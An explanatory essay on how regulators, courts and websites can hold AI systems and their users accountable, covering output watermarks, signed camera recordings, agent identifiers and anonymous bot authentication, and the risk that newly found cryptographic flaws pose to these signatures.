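People who oversee AI companies have questions such as which system caused some harm, who runs it, and whether its safeguards worked, while a newsroom checking a photo wants to know whether to publish it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that after an incident, an investigator may not know whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut the system down.

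Legislators adopted output marking mainly to help people recognise AI content, so the case for it as an oversight tool is largely an inference from how it works. The same is true of the case for capture certification.

### What marked output can tell a regulator

Marking makes AI developers responsible for labeling the content their systems generate, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to inspect. The regulator can open an account with each company, generate a thousand pictures and count how many carry the mark, without asking anything of people who make their own pictures.

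A mark can also help outsiders trace harmful content to its provider. Suppose fact-checkers collect 400 fake recordings of officials before an election. The marks show that 240 came from version 1 of a voice generator and 60 from version 2, while 100 recordings have no mark. Version 1 looks worse until the regulator asks how much each version produced. If the totals were 60 million and five million recordings, the rates would be

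240 ÷ 60 = 4 fakes per million

60 ÷ 5 = 12 fakes per million

Version 2 produced such fakes three times as often, so the regulator has a reason to ask what changed in its safeguards, and it can do so without any user's name. California's hidden disclosure already includes the system's name and version. The compulsory European mark shows only that AI was involved, and the presence of a SynthID watermark no longer identifies one company because several now use it. In those cases the investigator would need a payload, a manifest or the provider's help to identify the system and version.

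The 100 unmarked recordings don't count against any company, so if the regulator published a ranking, a company that marked everything could look worse than one that marked nothing.

Marks could also help developers track AI text in training data. When a model shows an odd habit, researchers may want to know whether it learned the habit from another model's writing. Suppose AI wrote 300,000 of the one million documents in a collection, and 180,000 of those have a readable watermark. Removing the watermarked documents would reduce the AI-written share from 30% to about 15% (120,000 of 820,000). But a developer can usually detect only its own watermark, so the European code's February 2027 deadline for making detectors work together could matter for training data as well as newsrooms.

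Watermarks would be less useful to a ministry consulting the public on an AI bill. If 12,000 of 20,000 replies carried a watermark, officials would learn that AI had chosen much of the wording in those replies, but not whether one lobbyist had sent them all or 12,000 people had asked for help with their English. Limiting each personhood credential to one reply would address that question better. To check for watermarks, the ministry might also have to send the replies to an AI company's detector, including replies that criticise the company.

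All of this depends on providers that comply, and open-weight models let the people a regulator most wants to find avoid the marks.

### What signed recordings can tell a court

A camera's signature stays just as useful when somebody releases a new image generator, because checking it requires no knowledge of the generator. Signed photographs and video can also give regulators, courts and the public evidence that does not come from the company under investigation. Suppose a driverless car hits someone at a march, and the manufacturer says its logs show that the car stopped. A court could check that claim against a bystander's signed video. An inspector could similarly sign photographs of the machines in a data centre.

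This independence is incomplete because some AI developers also certify photographs. Google issues the certificates for Pixel photos, and Apple signs reference images on its own servers. If the car ran on software from the company that certified the video, a court might reasonably ask for footage from another company's camera too.

Cameras also record only the outside of an AI system. The bystander's video might show that the car kept moving, but not whether its software missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance. An employee's photo of alarming test results on a screen would carry a valid signature even if somebody had invented the results. If only five people had access to the results, the photo could also expose the employee.

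Certification shifts the burden of proof from developers to everyone else. When a company releases a convincing video generator, people have a new reason to doubt a bystander's video, and the bystander needs a phone that signs recordings and an intact record to answer them. Even these may not be enough, since Buchanan got Pixel phones to sign images they had not captured. Marking therefore seems better suited to holding developers responsible for what their systems produce, while signed recordings are more useful for checking a company's account of events outside its computers.

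### Should people prove they are human, or should agents carry IDs?

An AI agent acts on a person's behalf, for example by booking a flight or making a phone call, and may leave no picture or article to mark. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) puts the share of web requests made by agents and other automated software at 57.4%.

As AI agents become common, websites could ask every human user for a personhood credential, or they could ask agents to identify themselves, which would put more of the work on the companies that run them. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes an ID for each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and could link to safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created. A watermark does not normally identify a particular instance, but it could carry such an ID, and a C2PA manifest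 could link to one.

Chan and colleagues describe how this might help the police investigate scam calls:

1. A scammer's agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps using different AI companies.
2. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a telephone service, which stores the ID with the record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the service gives the records to the police.
4. The police approach the AI companies, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs.
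5. Links between the IDs lead from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

The police could also try to trace the sub-agents' IP addresses. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only that IDs would save time, not necessarily that they would solve otherwise impossible cases. A scammer could also run the agents on his own computer without IDs. The telephone service could refuse unidentified agents, but this would shut out honest people who run their own, unless they could easily get IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated certificates for websites.

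An agent without an ID can pretend to be a person. Even if every honest agent identified itself, the remaining traffic would mix humans with dishonest agents, so websites would still have a reason to ask people to prove they are human. Agent IDs can reduce the demand for personhood checks but probably cannot end it.

The 2024 proposal limits the problem by focusing on consequential actions, such as large payments and contacting people. It recommends small experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services. This division seems sensible because a bank can ask an agent for its ID before a transfer without anyone having to prove they are human to read a public web page.

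### Agent identifiers in 2026

The schemes now in use or under development mostly identify the company behind an agent, which is less than Chan and colleagues proposed. The Internet Engineering Task Force's working group charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers AI agents that visit websites for people but explicitly excludes authenticating those people. In this kind of scheme, a company publishes a public key on its own web domain and signs its agent's requests with the matching private key, so a website can tell a real Meta agent from an impostor.

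*Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around 12 October. Few requests carried a signature by the end of that month. If the signature identifies only Muse, a signed request could have come from anyone who uses Muse.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, argued in November that websites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who acts through an AI agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). It already offers its customers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take its ideas to standards bodies, but has not named the members.

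The effect on privacy depends on whether such a hash is different for each website. If it is, a shop could ban a person, but two shops could not use the hash to compare their records of her. A single value used everywhere would let websites track her across the web, as a tracking cookie does.

US agencies are working on identity too. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for AI agents and said the government had no unified system for them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST, the federal standards agency, published a concept paper in February and was still developing its ideas in October, when Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued a series on the subject. But NIST's project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the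 future of AI security* notes, so it leaves out scammers' agents, at least for now.

Many people currently give AI agents their own passwords. NIST warns that this creates gaps in accountability. If a website receives only a correct password, its operator may be unable to tell whether the customer or her agent made a purchase.

### What an agent can reveal about its user

An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Visits to several airline websites would reveal much less. If the agent used the same identifier with the airline, a clinic and a recruiter, anyone who combined their records could learn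 about both the condition and the interview.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an AI agent's identifier could still lead to a person even if it contained no personal data. The times and details of the agent's activities might reveal who was using it, or a government might force the company to disclose which account the identifier belonged to. Using a new identifier for each task would make the activities harder to link, much as one-use certificates do for Pixel photos. The company could still keep a list of the identifiers, and an agent that ran for months under one identifier would build up a long record.

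Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish linking an agent to a legal identity from publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when needed, much as internet providers can identify customers in criminal investigations. They also warn that reducing anonymity, or even threatening to, could discourage whistleblowers. For example, a source at an AI company might not let her agent contact a journalist if a warrant could later connect the message to her.

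In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose that no outsider should be able to trace a credential to a particular agent. An organisation called an anchor checks an agent's operator and issues an endorsement. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it has a valid endorsement, without showing which one. The website gives the agent a credential that limits its requests. If an anchor had endorsed 5,000 agents, the website could hold each of them to 1,000 requests a day but could not tell which one was visiting.

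This protects the user but reduces oversight somewhat. Rescorla and Barnes concede that websites could not use the credential to ban a particular agent or audit its behaviour. The police would also lose the trail of IDs in the scam-call example. The proposal is an early draft that has had little security analysis. It suits reading public pages, where limiting the volume of requests may be enough, better than bank transfers, where someone may need to recover the money.

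Oversight can require anonymity. At an IETF meeting (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor described a bot that checks what prices an anonymous human would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Similarly, a social network could change what it shows a researcher's bot that tests whether the network labels AI videos. The digital rights group EFF warns that cryptographic identification would let websites block dissidents and competitors as well as abusive bots. Facebook has already shut down the accounts of researchers who used automated tools to study misinformation, according to EFF (2026).

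### The mathematics behind the signatures

Signed photos, signed records on AI output and signed agent requests all depend on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. Personhood credentials depend on a similar assumption about proofs.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly relies. Researchers at the two companies made the discoveries independently, during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a bug in one product would not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to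 move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. The US National Security Agency had sounded more worried in an earlier notice, which called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

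Neither company has said whether the weaknesses affect signatures on photos, video or AI output. They have not named any algorithm, so only the few people with access to the findings can tell whether a particular camera uses an affected one. It is also unclear whether an attacker could forge signatures or only read encrypted messages. Content Credentials use the same certificate format as secure websites, so some overlap in algorithms is likely, but the shared format does not prove that the signatures are weak.

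If an attack recovered private keys from public ones, a forger could sign a fabricated image of a police beating as a camera photo without touching a phone. The forger could also attach a false "made by AI" record to the marcher's photo. Revoking one certificate would not help, because every certificate with the same kind of key would be vulnerable. A watermark might still work, because its detector looks for a hidden pattern instead of checking a public key.

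Such an attack would also weaken the claim that camera evidence is independent of AI developers. The Rupture Brief observes that knowledge of cryptography's weak points is increasingly limited to two AI companies and the officials they consult. Nothing suggests that either company has forged a photo, but a court hearing a case against one of them might want to know whether the company could have forged the signature on a key piece of evidence.

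Newer algorithms need scrutiny too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack can recover keys for a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours and then sign chosen messages. No production system was affected. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the December findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography.

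Apple signs each reference image with two algorithms, which offers some protection because a forger would have to break both if the viewer's software required both signatures. Older photos need a different remedy. If an attack became public in 2028, a forger could sign a new fake and date it 2026, making the marcher's real photo look no more reliable than the fake. A newspaper could prepare by having an outside service time-stamp the photo now with a post-quantum signature, which would show that the file existed before the attack. The service needs only the photo's hash, so the newspaper would not have to share the picture or the marcher's name.
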